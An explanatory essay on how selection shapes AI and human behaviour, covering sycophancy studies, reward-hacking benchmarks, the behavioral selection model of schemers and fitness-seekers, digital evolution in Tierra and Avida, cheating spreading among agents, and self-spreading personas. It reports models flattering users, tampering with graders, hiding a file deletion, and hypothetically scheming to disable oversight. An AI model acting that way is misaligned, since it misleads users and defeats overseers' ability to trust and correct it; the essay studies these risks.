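Sycophancy is too widespread for one company's mistake to explain it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models from seven developers. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done 47% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models on average told them they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

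Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher for quality than answers that did not take their side. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again, even though it left them less inclined to make peace with the other person.

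When people can compare chatbot styles directly, about half choose the sycophantic one. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked to three unlabelled chatbots. One supported the user's views, one stayed neutral and one raised objections, but all three had the same instructions about tone. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the supportive one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who preferred the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice.

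Users do not always reward agreement. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) cites experiments in which sycophancy lowered trust when the chatbot was also very friendly, because people found the combination fake or manipulative. If so, users would favour moderate flattery over extreme flattery, and sycophancy would stop increasing at some point even if developers did nothing.

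Users' preferences affect later models only if they influence training or copying, as when a company trains on users' ratings or keeps the version that brings people back. Cheng and colleagues point out that developers have little incentive to curb a trait that increases use. But finding sycophancy in 11 models does not show that users selected for it independently in each one. Developers may have trained on similar human ratings, or one model may have learned sycophancy from another's output.

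It is also unclear whether sycophancy is declining overall. In August 2025, Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reported that it occurred regularly in Anthropic's Claude models, which sometimes confirmed users' delusions. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% on a sycophancy test in the safety company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. These tests and those of Cheng and colleagues measured different things, so their results do not form a trend.

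### The model that users brought back

Users' attachment has kept at least one model available for longer. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested, and the company reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the old model, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It restored GPT-4o only for subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them had wanted more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

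On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, after a six-month reprieve, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) called this a "calculated breach of trust", but OpenAI went ahead. Developers could still connect their own software to the model, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

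The 0.1% figure is a poor measure of how many people would have chosen GPT-4o on equal terms, because another model was the default and people without a subscription could not select GPT-4o at all. Use of a model depends heavily on where the company puts it in the menu.

Keeping a model in service is also different from passing its traits to later models. The protest's effect on them depended on what OpenAI carried over, and the company says that the feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users of those models could choose a friendly style and adjust how warm and enthusiastic the answers were. Designers deliberately put GPT-4o's warmth into its successors as an option, so the trait outlasted the model's place in ChatGPT. A model with adjustable warmth can satisfy both people who want a friend and people who want a tool, so users have less reason to choose between models on that trait.

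Shortly before GPT-4o's retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were trying to copy the model themselves. OpenAI had not published GPT-4o's weights, so these copies could imitate its style or connect to the original through OpenAI's service, but could not inherit its weights. With an open model, users could have continued the lineage without the company's consent.

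### How graders select for cheating

Much of today's training relies on automatic graders instead of users' opinions. A grader might run a program the model wrote and check whether the output is right. Training makes high-scoring behavior more likely, whether or not the designers wanted it. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model gets a high score without properly doing the task.

Cheating can spread if a grader merely fails to detect it. Suppose a coding model passes a test 40% of the time when it tries to solve the problem, and 90% of the time when it writes the expected outputs straight into the program. If each kind of answer becomes more common in proportion to its success, the ratio of cheating to honest answers grows by a factor of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, each round. Cheating that starts at 1% of answers reaches 57% after six rounds. On an easier problem, where honest attempts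 succeed 80% of the time, cheating reaches only 2% after six rounds.

By this reasoning, training favours cheating much more strongly on hard tasks than on easy ones. But the calculation treats the two kinds of answer as separate populations, whereas real training changes weights that all answers share. If cheating is rewarded on hard tasks, the habit can therefore spread to easy ones where the model had no need to cheat.

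METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models from several developers had exploited bugs in its scoring code and interfered with the set-up of tasks. The models could recognise that users would not want this, and disavowed cheating when METR asked about it, so they probably had not simply misunderstood the task. By September 2026, typical exploits took more steps, and more complex ones, than before, according to several sources cited in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026).

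Cheating of this kind arises through training, so a new model can learn it without being copied from one that cheats. If a company starts the successor from random weights but reuses the old graders, it will recreate the conditions that favoured cheating. Fixing the graders can reduce cheating in the next model, even if the previous one cheated often and sold well.

### Why the same behaviour can have different motives

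Knowing that training favours a behaviour does not explain why an AI behaves that way. In 2025 the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model to address this problem. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains the basics. The unit of selection is a *cognitive pattern*, meaning something inside the AI that drives its choices. In this model, a pattern is selected for if it leads to actions in training that cause that same pattern to have influence once the AI is in use.

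The post describes several kinds of pattern that would do well:

- **Fitness-seekers** want influence in deployment for its own sake, or want something closely tied to it, such as reward.
- **Schemers** want something else in the long run. They seek influence because it will give them the power to get it.
- **Kludges** are collections of narrower aims that happened to earn reward in training, such as flattering the user or writing the expected test outputs into a program.

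A grader that rewards hard-coded answers can reward models with different motivations. A fitness-seeker writes such answers to earn reward, a schemer writes them to get through training with its aims intact, and a kludge simply has a drive to write them. All three patterns can produce the highest-scoring behaviour, and the grader gives them the same score.

The difference appears when the AI has new options. A schemer might disable the systems people use to oversee it or interfere with the training of later models. A capable fitness-seeker might find inventive ways to get reward that were not possible in training. A kludge would probably keep using its old tricks rather than carry out a plan unlike anything it had practised. This is why the post warns against treating all reward hacking as equally good or bad news.

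In the Price equation, motives that lead to identical behaviour do not covary with fitness, so selection cannot favour one over another. Which motive prevails then depends on which was there first, or which gradient descent reaches most easily. But if scheming takes up effort that could have gone into the task, or if graders occasionally detect it, training will favour the alternatives.

The follow-up also acknowledges that the behavioral selection model ignores what happens when an AI reflects on its own aims, which might turn out to be the main influence on them. It predicts that AI motives will keep changing after release, through something like culture, if AI systems get better at remembering and at communicating with one another. Selection in training would then only partly explain AI motives, just as natural selection in the distant past only partly explains human ones.

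### Cheating in different model families

Developers' models differ greatly in how often they cheat. In December 2026, Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models on ordinary tasks that gave an agent an opportunity to cheat. Gray Swan used 25 scenarios and ran each version of a scenario five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating included tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

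The table combines figures from Gray Swan's own page with others reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

| Developer | Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
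| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The two OpenAI models have similar rates of cheating, and so do the two Anthropic models. Inheritance within a family could explain that, but so could similar training at the same company. Google's models don't show the same family resemblance, because the gap between its best and worst is larger than the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7. If the Gemini 4 models inherited much from the 3.8 generation, they did not inherit its rate of cheating. That would be a change in transmission made by engineers, not evidence that models that cheat less leave more successors.

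Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, has its own test, CheatBench. In October 2026, IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gave the chance of cheating on CheatBench as 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok. Both tests put Claude well ahead of Grok. But the rate for Claude Opus 5.5 is more than twice as high on CheatBench as on Gray Swan's test, so a model's percentage depends on the conditions in which it is tested.

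The problem can persist even when measured rates are low. The UK AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its tests of hacking skills, and regards its counts as minimums because the monitor may miss cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five of the OpenAI and Anthropic models tested cheated at times. When the institute asked the models about it afterwards, they called the behaviour wrong less than half the time. Penalising misconduct that graders can see may also favour misconduct that a model does not mention.

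### Has competition rewarded safer models?

The Gray Swan results are still good evidence against the idea that competition must make models less trustworthy. OpenAI and Anthropic compete intensely, and their models took the seven best places. According to IT Brew, the two companies also make the best-performing agents on a test of paid freelance work. If capability and good behaviour always conflicted, the most capable agents should have been among those that cheated most. But this comparison is between companies, and a company with more money and staff may be better at both. Capability and good behaviour could still conflict within a single company's training.

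Safety also has separate parts, and a developer can do well on one and badly on another. Gray Swan ran a separate test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against its Gemini 4 Carbon, the two best results, compared with 94.3% against Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Google therefore had the models most resistant to these attacks, while some of its other models cheated far more often than their rivals.

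Customers have reason to care about both problems, since a cheating agent leaves them with work that only looks finished. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, says businesses that run open models themselves want good behaviour built in, and hopes public rankings will start a "race to the top". That would be selection by the market, but the rankings are too new to show whether buyers will act on them. The improvements so far are easier to attribute to developers than to buyers. After the GPT-4o episode, for example, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block a release over bad behaviour even when users liked the model.

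Boudry sees such pressure as domestication. He says that companies, regulators and consumers all push for obedient and helpful AI, to the point of making it sycophantic. Sycophancy does fit the idea of domestication, because a flattering chatbot is not rebellious. But here selection for pleasing people produced a system that served them worse, so even a thoroughly domesticated AI can be bad for its owner.

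## What happens when digital systems reproduce without a human selector?

Since about 1990, researchers have run populations of small computer programs that nobody scores or selects. A program becomes common if it gets copied more than its neighbours, which makes these populations the closest laboratory version of the ecosystem scenario. The populations soon evolved parasites and cheats. Language-model agents do not normally reproduce this way, but they imitate one another, and experiments in 2026 measured how far behaviour can spread among them.

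### Tierra

The best-known of these worlds is Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). It is a block of computer memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with a single program, 80 instructions long, that did nothing except copy itself:

1. The program searches memory for the patterns that mark its own beginning and end, and works out its length from their positions.
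2. It reserves an empty block of memory of that length.
3. It runs its copying procedure, which writes its instructions into the new block one at a time.
4. It divides. The copy starts to run, and the original begins another.

Ray made the copying slightly unreliable. The system flipped a random bit about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, or one error in every 12 to 31 copies of the original program. Once the memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs. It generally deleted the oldest first, but it deleted programs that made many errors sooner.

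The first parasites needed only one changed bit, which turned the pattern that marks the copying procedure into the pattern that marks the program's end. A program with this mutation measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those 45, so its offspring have no copying procedure. But Tierra lets programs run each other's code, though it stops them from writing over each other. When the short program looks for a copying procedure, it finds and uses a neighbour's. It has much less to copy than its host, and Ray describes it as the better competitor. Such parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions, which took less than an hour on Ray's laptop.

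Some programs in Tierra then evolved resistance to parasites. When Ray placed a parasite between two programs of an evolved 79-instruction type, the parasite soon died out, whereas it could coexist indefinitely with the original 80-instruction program. A 51-instruction parasite later evolved that could get around the resistance. Other programs became hyper-parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying procedure, it never got control back, and its processor time then went into copying the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites extinct. Some of the hyper-parasites' descendants could reproduce only in groups, and cheats that exploited the groups then evolved.

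Ray did not design these strategies or pick which programs would reproduce, but he set the conditions that favoured them. If Tierra gives every program the same amount of processor time, short programs have an advantage. If it gives time in proportion to length, that advantage disappears, and if time increases faster than length, long programs have the advantage.

### Avida

Avida, a similar system, allows controlled tests of strict coevolution, which are very difficult with butterflies and milkweeds. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) used Avida to ask whether parasites make their hosts more complex.

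A host in the experiment had to perform at least one of nine logical operations to get the resources it needed to reproduce. Harder operations brought no more resources than easier ones. A parasite could infect any host that performed an operation it could also perform, and it then took 80% of the host's processor time. All the populations began with hosts that could perform only the simplest operation. The hardest operation evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without them.

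Zaman and colleagues then broke the feedback between hosts and parasites. In one set of runs, they froze the mix of parasites. In another, they replayed the changes parasites had gone through in earlier runs, so the parasites changed but did not respond to the current hosts. In both cases, the hosts became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than hosts whose parasites evolved in response to them. That difference is good evidence of coevolution in the strict sense.

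The parasites had this effect because they kept old abilities. Many could perform four or five operations, including some that most hosts no longer performed, so a host could not escape by going back to an earlier operation. It needed a new one, which was usually harder.

Digital organisms can also evolve ways around an experimenter's controls. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes by Joel Lehman and colleagues, includes a case from Avida. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, wanted to stop his organisms from evolving faster reproduction. He tested each new mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Reproduction rates rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. After Ofria made the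 inputs random, organisms evolved to use their faster method only some of the time, so some passed the test by chance.

In the dispute about deceptive AI, Boudry and Friederich objected that a system must already be selfish before it has a reason to fool its testers. Ofria's organisms had no reasons for what they did, but selection still produced programs that behaved differently when they were tested.

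### Why these worlds stayed small

Ray deliberately ran Tierra on a virtual computer, a machine simulated inside a real one. He warned that programs evolving in a real computer's own code might become viruses or worms that would be hard to eradicate because they kept changing. The real computer handles Tierra's programs only as data, like the text in a word processor.

Ray also doubted that real machine code could evolve much, because almost any random change breaks it. He gave Tierra a language of only 32 instructions, in which programs find pieces of code by matching patterns instead of using exact addresses. This made mutated programs more likely to work.

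The same artificial surroundings limited what could evolve. Tierra's programs could compete only for memory and processor time, and could exploit only each other. In the Avida experiment, no host could evolve anything harder than the ninth operation. Ray hoped to set off something like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of animal diversity more than 500 million years ago, but acknowledged that his results fell far short.

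### Prompts in a simulated market

Language models give evolving programs much richer abilities to start from. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions for money. All the agents used the same model and differed only in their system prompts. When an agent went bankrupt, the software replaced it with one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt used by one of the five most profitable agents. The agents did not know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not plan around the rules.

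In one market, wrong answers cost money. In another, the agents paid for each token (a short piece of text) they produced. In a third set of runs there was no money, and the software replaced two agents at random each round. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37%, then 94% | 312, then 443 |
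| Tokens cost money | 37%, then 10% | 309, then 160 |
| Random replacement | 38%, then 67% | 310, then 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market, although nobody penalised it. Agents that write out their working use more tokens and make fewer mistakes, and the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82. Selection for short answers therefore removed correct ones. Strong selection on one trait also changed another, as described earlier for docility and capability, and here it happened in actual AI agents.

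Accuracy also seemed to rise under random replacement, without selection, though with only ten runs the increase could be chance. If it was real, the model that reworded the prompts must have tended to make them more careful, which would be a transmission effect in the Price equation. Some of the rise to 94% in the first market might then have happened without selection, and selection in the second market would have had to overcome this tendency.

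Many experiments on evolving agents have no such control. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which agents repeatedly chose whether to give to one another. The top half survived each generation and advised newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and did not rise reliably among those built on Gemini 1.5. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that biased rewriting of strategies could explain the changes.

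Pilgrim and colleagues' market is only partly free of a human selector. Nobody chose which prompts to keep, but the researchers set the prices and their software did the copying. The researchers compare the market to an ordinary evolutionary search that measures fitness in money.

### Cheating that spreads by imitation

Behaviour can spread through a group of agents even if none of them reproduces. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. It was instructed not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to report a problem it could not solve as specified.

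Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Whether a cheat was labeled accepted or rejected mattered, but even rejected cheats could lead other agents to cheat. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents appear to take an accepted cheat as permission, and that any cheat, even a rejected one, shows them how to pass a test that honest code always fails.

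Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheat in each. Every agent could see six neighbours' latest code, without labels. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% were cheating after three rounds.

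This loosely meets Lewontin's conditions, because the solutions varied, agents imitated some more than others, and imitations resembled what they imitated. But the resemblance did not last when the networks moved to a second problem, where none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In another experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, not much above the 32% among agents that had started with an empty record.

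The results also depend heavily on the model. Most experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid supplied the first cheat in most experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it would begin.

### Can ideas form lineages among agents?

An idea lasts longer if it makes agents pass it on. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, used an evolutionary search to create such ideas, then tested them in small teams and in long chains of agents. If a carrier meets $k$ other agents and convinces each with probability $p$, the idea spreads when

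$$pk > 1$$

At a probability of 50%, for example, each carrier has to meet more than two others. A brief warning in the agents' instructions brought the probability close to zero. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and some models resisted almost all of them.

Many ideas changed as they spread, because each agent put them in its own words. One idea that began as praise of American technology kept spreading but lost its original content, ending as a remark about the software the agents were running on. Ideas that agents copied word for word kept their content much better. Rewording therefore supplies the variation that exact copying lacks, but it can destroy heredity.

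*GlossoGen* (2026) found stronger inheritance in a different setting. Language-model agents invented languages, some of which could be taught to new agents, including agents that could not invent such a language themselves. *GlossoGen* describes this as having the ingredients of cumulative cultural evolution, in which improvements build up over generations. *TerraLingua* (2026) created a world with some of the other ingredients, where agents die and new ones replace them, but their records remain. Both are laboratory worlds, and having these ingredients does not show that improvements accumulate for long.

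The largest natural test is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents there for a month. The agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, adopted the habits of each community and objected when others broke its norms. Hostile posts early in a discussion led to more conflict in the replies. Although this looks like culture, agents built on the same few models may also behave alike without copying each other. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which analysed about 185,000 active agents over eight months, notes continuing debate about how many accounts are really agents and how much people are involved. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched Moltbook for ideas that spread themselves and found several attempts but no evidence of great success.

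### Personas that people copy

Some chatbot personas seem to spread with human help. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes a pattern among ChatGPT users, mostly of GPT-4o, that became common in April 2025. A user would come to believe that the chatbot had awakened as a character, which spoke of consciousness, recursion and spirals. The user then posted the character's writings online, often with a "seed", a prompt meant to bring out similar characters in other people's chats. Some users also shared a "spore", a longer description that could restore a particular character in a new chat or a different model.

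Seed prompts could evolve if people copy the ones that work best. Copying preserves their text accurately, users can change it, and some prompts may spread further than others. People do the copying, but nobody sets a common goal for it. Lopez tried a few seeds and found that about half produced the right sort of character, even in GPT-5.

The evidence that selection shaped these personas is weak. Lopez manually reviewed hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly more, but does not report a sampling method or how many copies each seed left. The pattern also took off around the time OpenAI updated GPT-4o and faded after the company removed that model in August. This timing suggests that the model's tendencies mattered more than competition between prompts.

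The personas' shared themes do not prove common descent either. Lopez thinks most users arrived at them independently. Papadopoulos and colleagues found similar themes in their self-spreading ideas, but the themes were about as common when a language model wrote such ideas from scratch as they were after many rounds of selection. Models apparently associate mystical talk of consciousness with spreading a message. When the researchers removed the themes, the ideas usually spread less well, so the themes may help ideas spread, but selection was not needed to produce them.

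Lopez calls a persona parasitic when it harms the user, for instance by feeding delusions. A commenter on the post objects that people who believe they are helping a conscious being may be acting out of misguided kindness, and that any explanation has to include those beliefs. That seems right, because people's beliefs determine which prompts they copy. But the objection is compatible with selection, since a claim to be conscious could help a prompt spread whether or not the claim is true.

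*Persona Parasitology* uses the comparison to make predictions. It argues that the text pattern is what gets copied and the persona is more like a symptom, so a kind and sincere character could belong to a pattern that harms people. Patterns that rely on a long relationship with one user should become less harmful, because they depend on that user continuing to function, while those that spread through public posts can do more damage and still spread. The essay predicts that distinct strains will appear by late 2026 and treats continued uniformity as evidence against strong selection, though it warns that there may have been too few rounds of copying for strains to form. Testing the prediction would require counts of descendants, which Lopez's survey lacks.

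### What self-copying models still lack

Müller and colleagues note that AI models have copied themselves in laboratory tests, but say this is not yet a consequence of evolution. Three more things would have to happen for evolution to follow.

A lineage of copied models continues only if the copies keep obtaining computers to run on and making further copies.

The copies would also have to differ in ways that their own copies inherit. Exact copies of the weights are identical, so variation is more likely to come from prompts and memories. Rana and Singh point to Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory while it works. These revisions would count as heritable variation only if the agent's copies received them.

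Finally, the systems would have to reproduce for many generations. In Tierra, a program needed roughly 800 instructions to copy itself, and a parasite that differed from the original program by only one bit appeared after the first few million instructions, or several thousand copies. Laboratory agents that have copied themselves a few times are far short of that number, although a population that was already copying itself could reach it quickly.

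### The comparison with computer viruses

Computer viruses already copy themselves outside laboratories, and Boudry calls them the closest analogue to feral AI. Hackers and defenders have been in an arms race for decades. A new virus has an advantage until security companies learn to recognise it, and some viruses alter their own code to delay detection. So far, defenders have always caught up before every computer was infected, and the damage has never been truly catastrophic. Boudry expects much the same of feral AI, with obedient AI systems helping to hunt it down.

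The record is reassuring about copying but offers less evidence about evolution. Ray observed that computer viruses could replicate but not evolve, and he considered real machine code too brittle for evolution to get far. New viruses came mainly from human programmers. Prompt-based agents are much less brittle. In an experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues that produced 1,751 reworded prompts, every agent still submitted an answer in every round, though many answers were wrong. Self-copying agents could therefore generate working variants without a programmer, which viruses mostly could not do.

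Boudry also argues that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. This is especially true of parasites that cannot survive without their hosts. Tierra's hyper-parasites, which could reproduce on their own, wiped out the parasites they exploited. Feral AI would at first be closer to an ordinary parasite, because it would depend on computers and electricity that people maintain. It would also be easier to detect than most computer viruses, because a capable model takes far more computing power to run than a few lines of hidden code.

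## How are people changing in response to AI?

Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, researchers have measured changes in how people speak, judge and work. The clearest changes are small and come from individual learning, in which someone picks up a word or a bias directly from an AI system. There is less evidence of cultural evolution, in which people pass habits learned from AI on to each other, and no evidence yet of genetic change.

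### Words that chatbots favour

Early versions of ChatGPT used some words, most famously "delve", much more often than people do, and these words soon became more common in writing. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compares news from 2020–2021 with news from 2023–2024, using 20 AI-associated words in each language. Their use rose in 26 languages and fell in eight, with an average increase of 15%, while use of matched ordinary words fell by 4.5%. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar rise in abstracts and talks at machine-learning conferences. But chatbots may have written some of the news, abstracts and scripts for the talks, so these increases could have happened without any change in people's own vocabulary.

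Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied unscripted speech in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. The study now covers 824,634 English-language podcast episodes up to April 2026, selected with software trained to recognise spontaneous talk. To estimate how common each word that ChatGPT favours would have been without ChatGPT, the researchers combined usage data for other words that it does not favour and whose use had followed the same path before its release.

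In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above this estimate 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The share was about 30% above the estimate in education and business podcasts and slightly below it in sports podcasts. The education result could be due to chance. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts. Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of the real release date and found no such rise.

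Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024, and in science and technology podcasts it was 15% below the estimate in the latest six months of data. By then the press and social media had made the word notorious as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it much less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed more common than expected.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether a chatbot can change someone's vocabulary. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two words for certain things, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. The players then spent three minutes on unrelated tasks before describing new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

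Because the words were chosen at random, the experiment is strong evidence that a machine's vocabulary can change a person's, but it covers only a few minutes. The effect was about as large as the one people have on each other in conversation, so people may pick up words from a machine much as they do from another person.

A smaller study of podcasts gave more mixed results. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 22 million words of unscripted talk from before and after 2022. Of 20 AI-associated words, 14 became more common, but only five of those increases were statistically significant, and "crucial" and "realm" became significantly rarer. "Delve" rose by 47%, close to the other study's figure, but only from about three uses per million words to four, which could easily be chance.

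Anderson and colleagues found a moderate overall rise, but their sample may have exaggerated it. They took equal numbers of episodes from each podcast in the two periods, but the episodes varied in length. One show, *Lex Fridman*, supplied 21% of the words before 2022 and 31% afterwards. If its guests had always used the words being studied more than other people, the average would have risen even if nobody had changed how they spoke.

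### Learning a machine's bias

People can pick up a machine's errors of judgement as well as its words. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed 50 people sets of 12 faces and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sadder, but the participants classified 53% of all the sets as sad. Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on these answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as sad.

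The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent. If the answers had nothing to do with the faces but 53% of them were "sad", the best strategy would be to predict "sad" every time. When Glickman and Sharot trained a network on random answers with this imbalance, it predicted "sad" every time. When they trained one on accurate answers with the same imbalance, its bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

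New participants then judged sets of faces alongside the biased network. In each round, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and decided whether to change theirs. Over 300 rounds, the share of sets they called sad in their first answers rose from 51% to 61%. They gave those answers before seeing the network's for the same faces, so they had learned its bias and were not just copying individual answers.

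When people worked with another person's answers instead, they did not become more biased. Participants who worked with the network but believed it was a person became less biased than those who knew it was an AI, reaching 55% by the end. The network's influence therefore came partly from its more biased answers and partly from people's trust in AI.

The same kind of learning can improve judgement. In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. Working with an accurate program reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A program that overestimated by about 25 points raised their estimates by about 2 points. Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more, but the two effects were equally large when Glickman and Sharot put them on a common scale.

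They also asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. People who saw these pictures became more likely to pick a white man when asked who was probably a financial manager, while people who saw abstract patterns did not. All these effects appeared during or soon after exposure, in tasks with little at stake, so they are weak evidence of lasting changes in belief.

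### Go players who learned from superhuman programs

The best evidence that AI can improve a human skill comes from the board game Go. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and a free program using similar methods came out in early 2017. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players, summarises earlier research which found that the quality of decisions in human Go games had been fairly steady until then. It rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and by two points in less than two years, then levelled off. Younger players improved more than older ones.

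Another Go study it summarises was a natural experiment with players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs. These players did not improve significantly, whereas players with access did. This suggests that the programs caused the improvement, although military service might also have left the army players less time to practise.

Go players did more than memorise the moves of AI programs. In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues reported that the novelty of human decisions was linked to their quality after the programs appeared. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* cites their finding that games from 2018 to 2021 had much more innovative openings and better moves. Go is an unusually favourable case, however, because players want to improve, can replay a game as often as they like, and can learn from a program that plays far better than any human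 teacher.

### Do doctors lose skill when AI helps them?

Doctors normally use AI to get through the day's work, and they may learn less from it than Go players do. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marked suspicious growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before and after the software was introduced. The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

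A fall of six percentage points would be serious if it came from loss of skill, but it may have come partly from a change in patients. Poland suspended a screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, nearly doubled. Budzyń and colleagues got a similar result after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. The clinics with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which would also happen if those rates had been high partly by luck.

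The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% at the same clinics before they had AI. In 20 earlier randomised trials, AI had raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points on average. The doctors may have become worse even with AI's help, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

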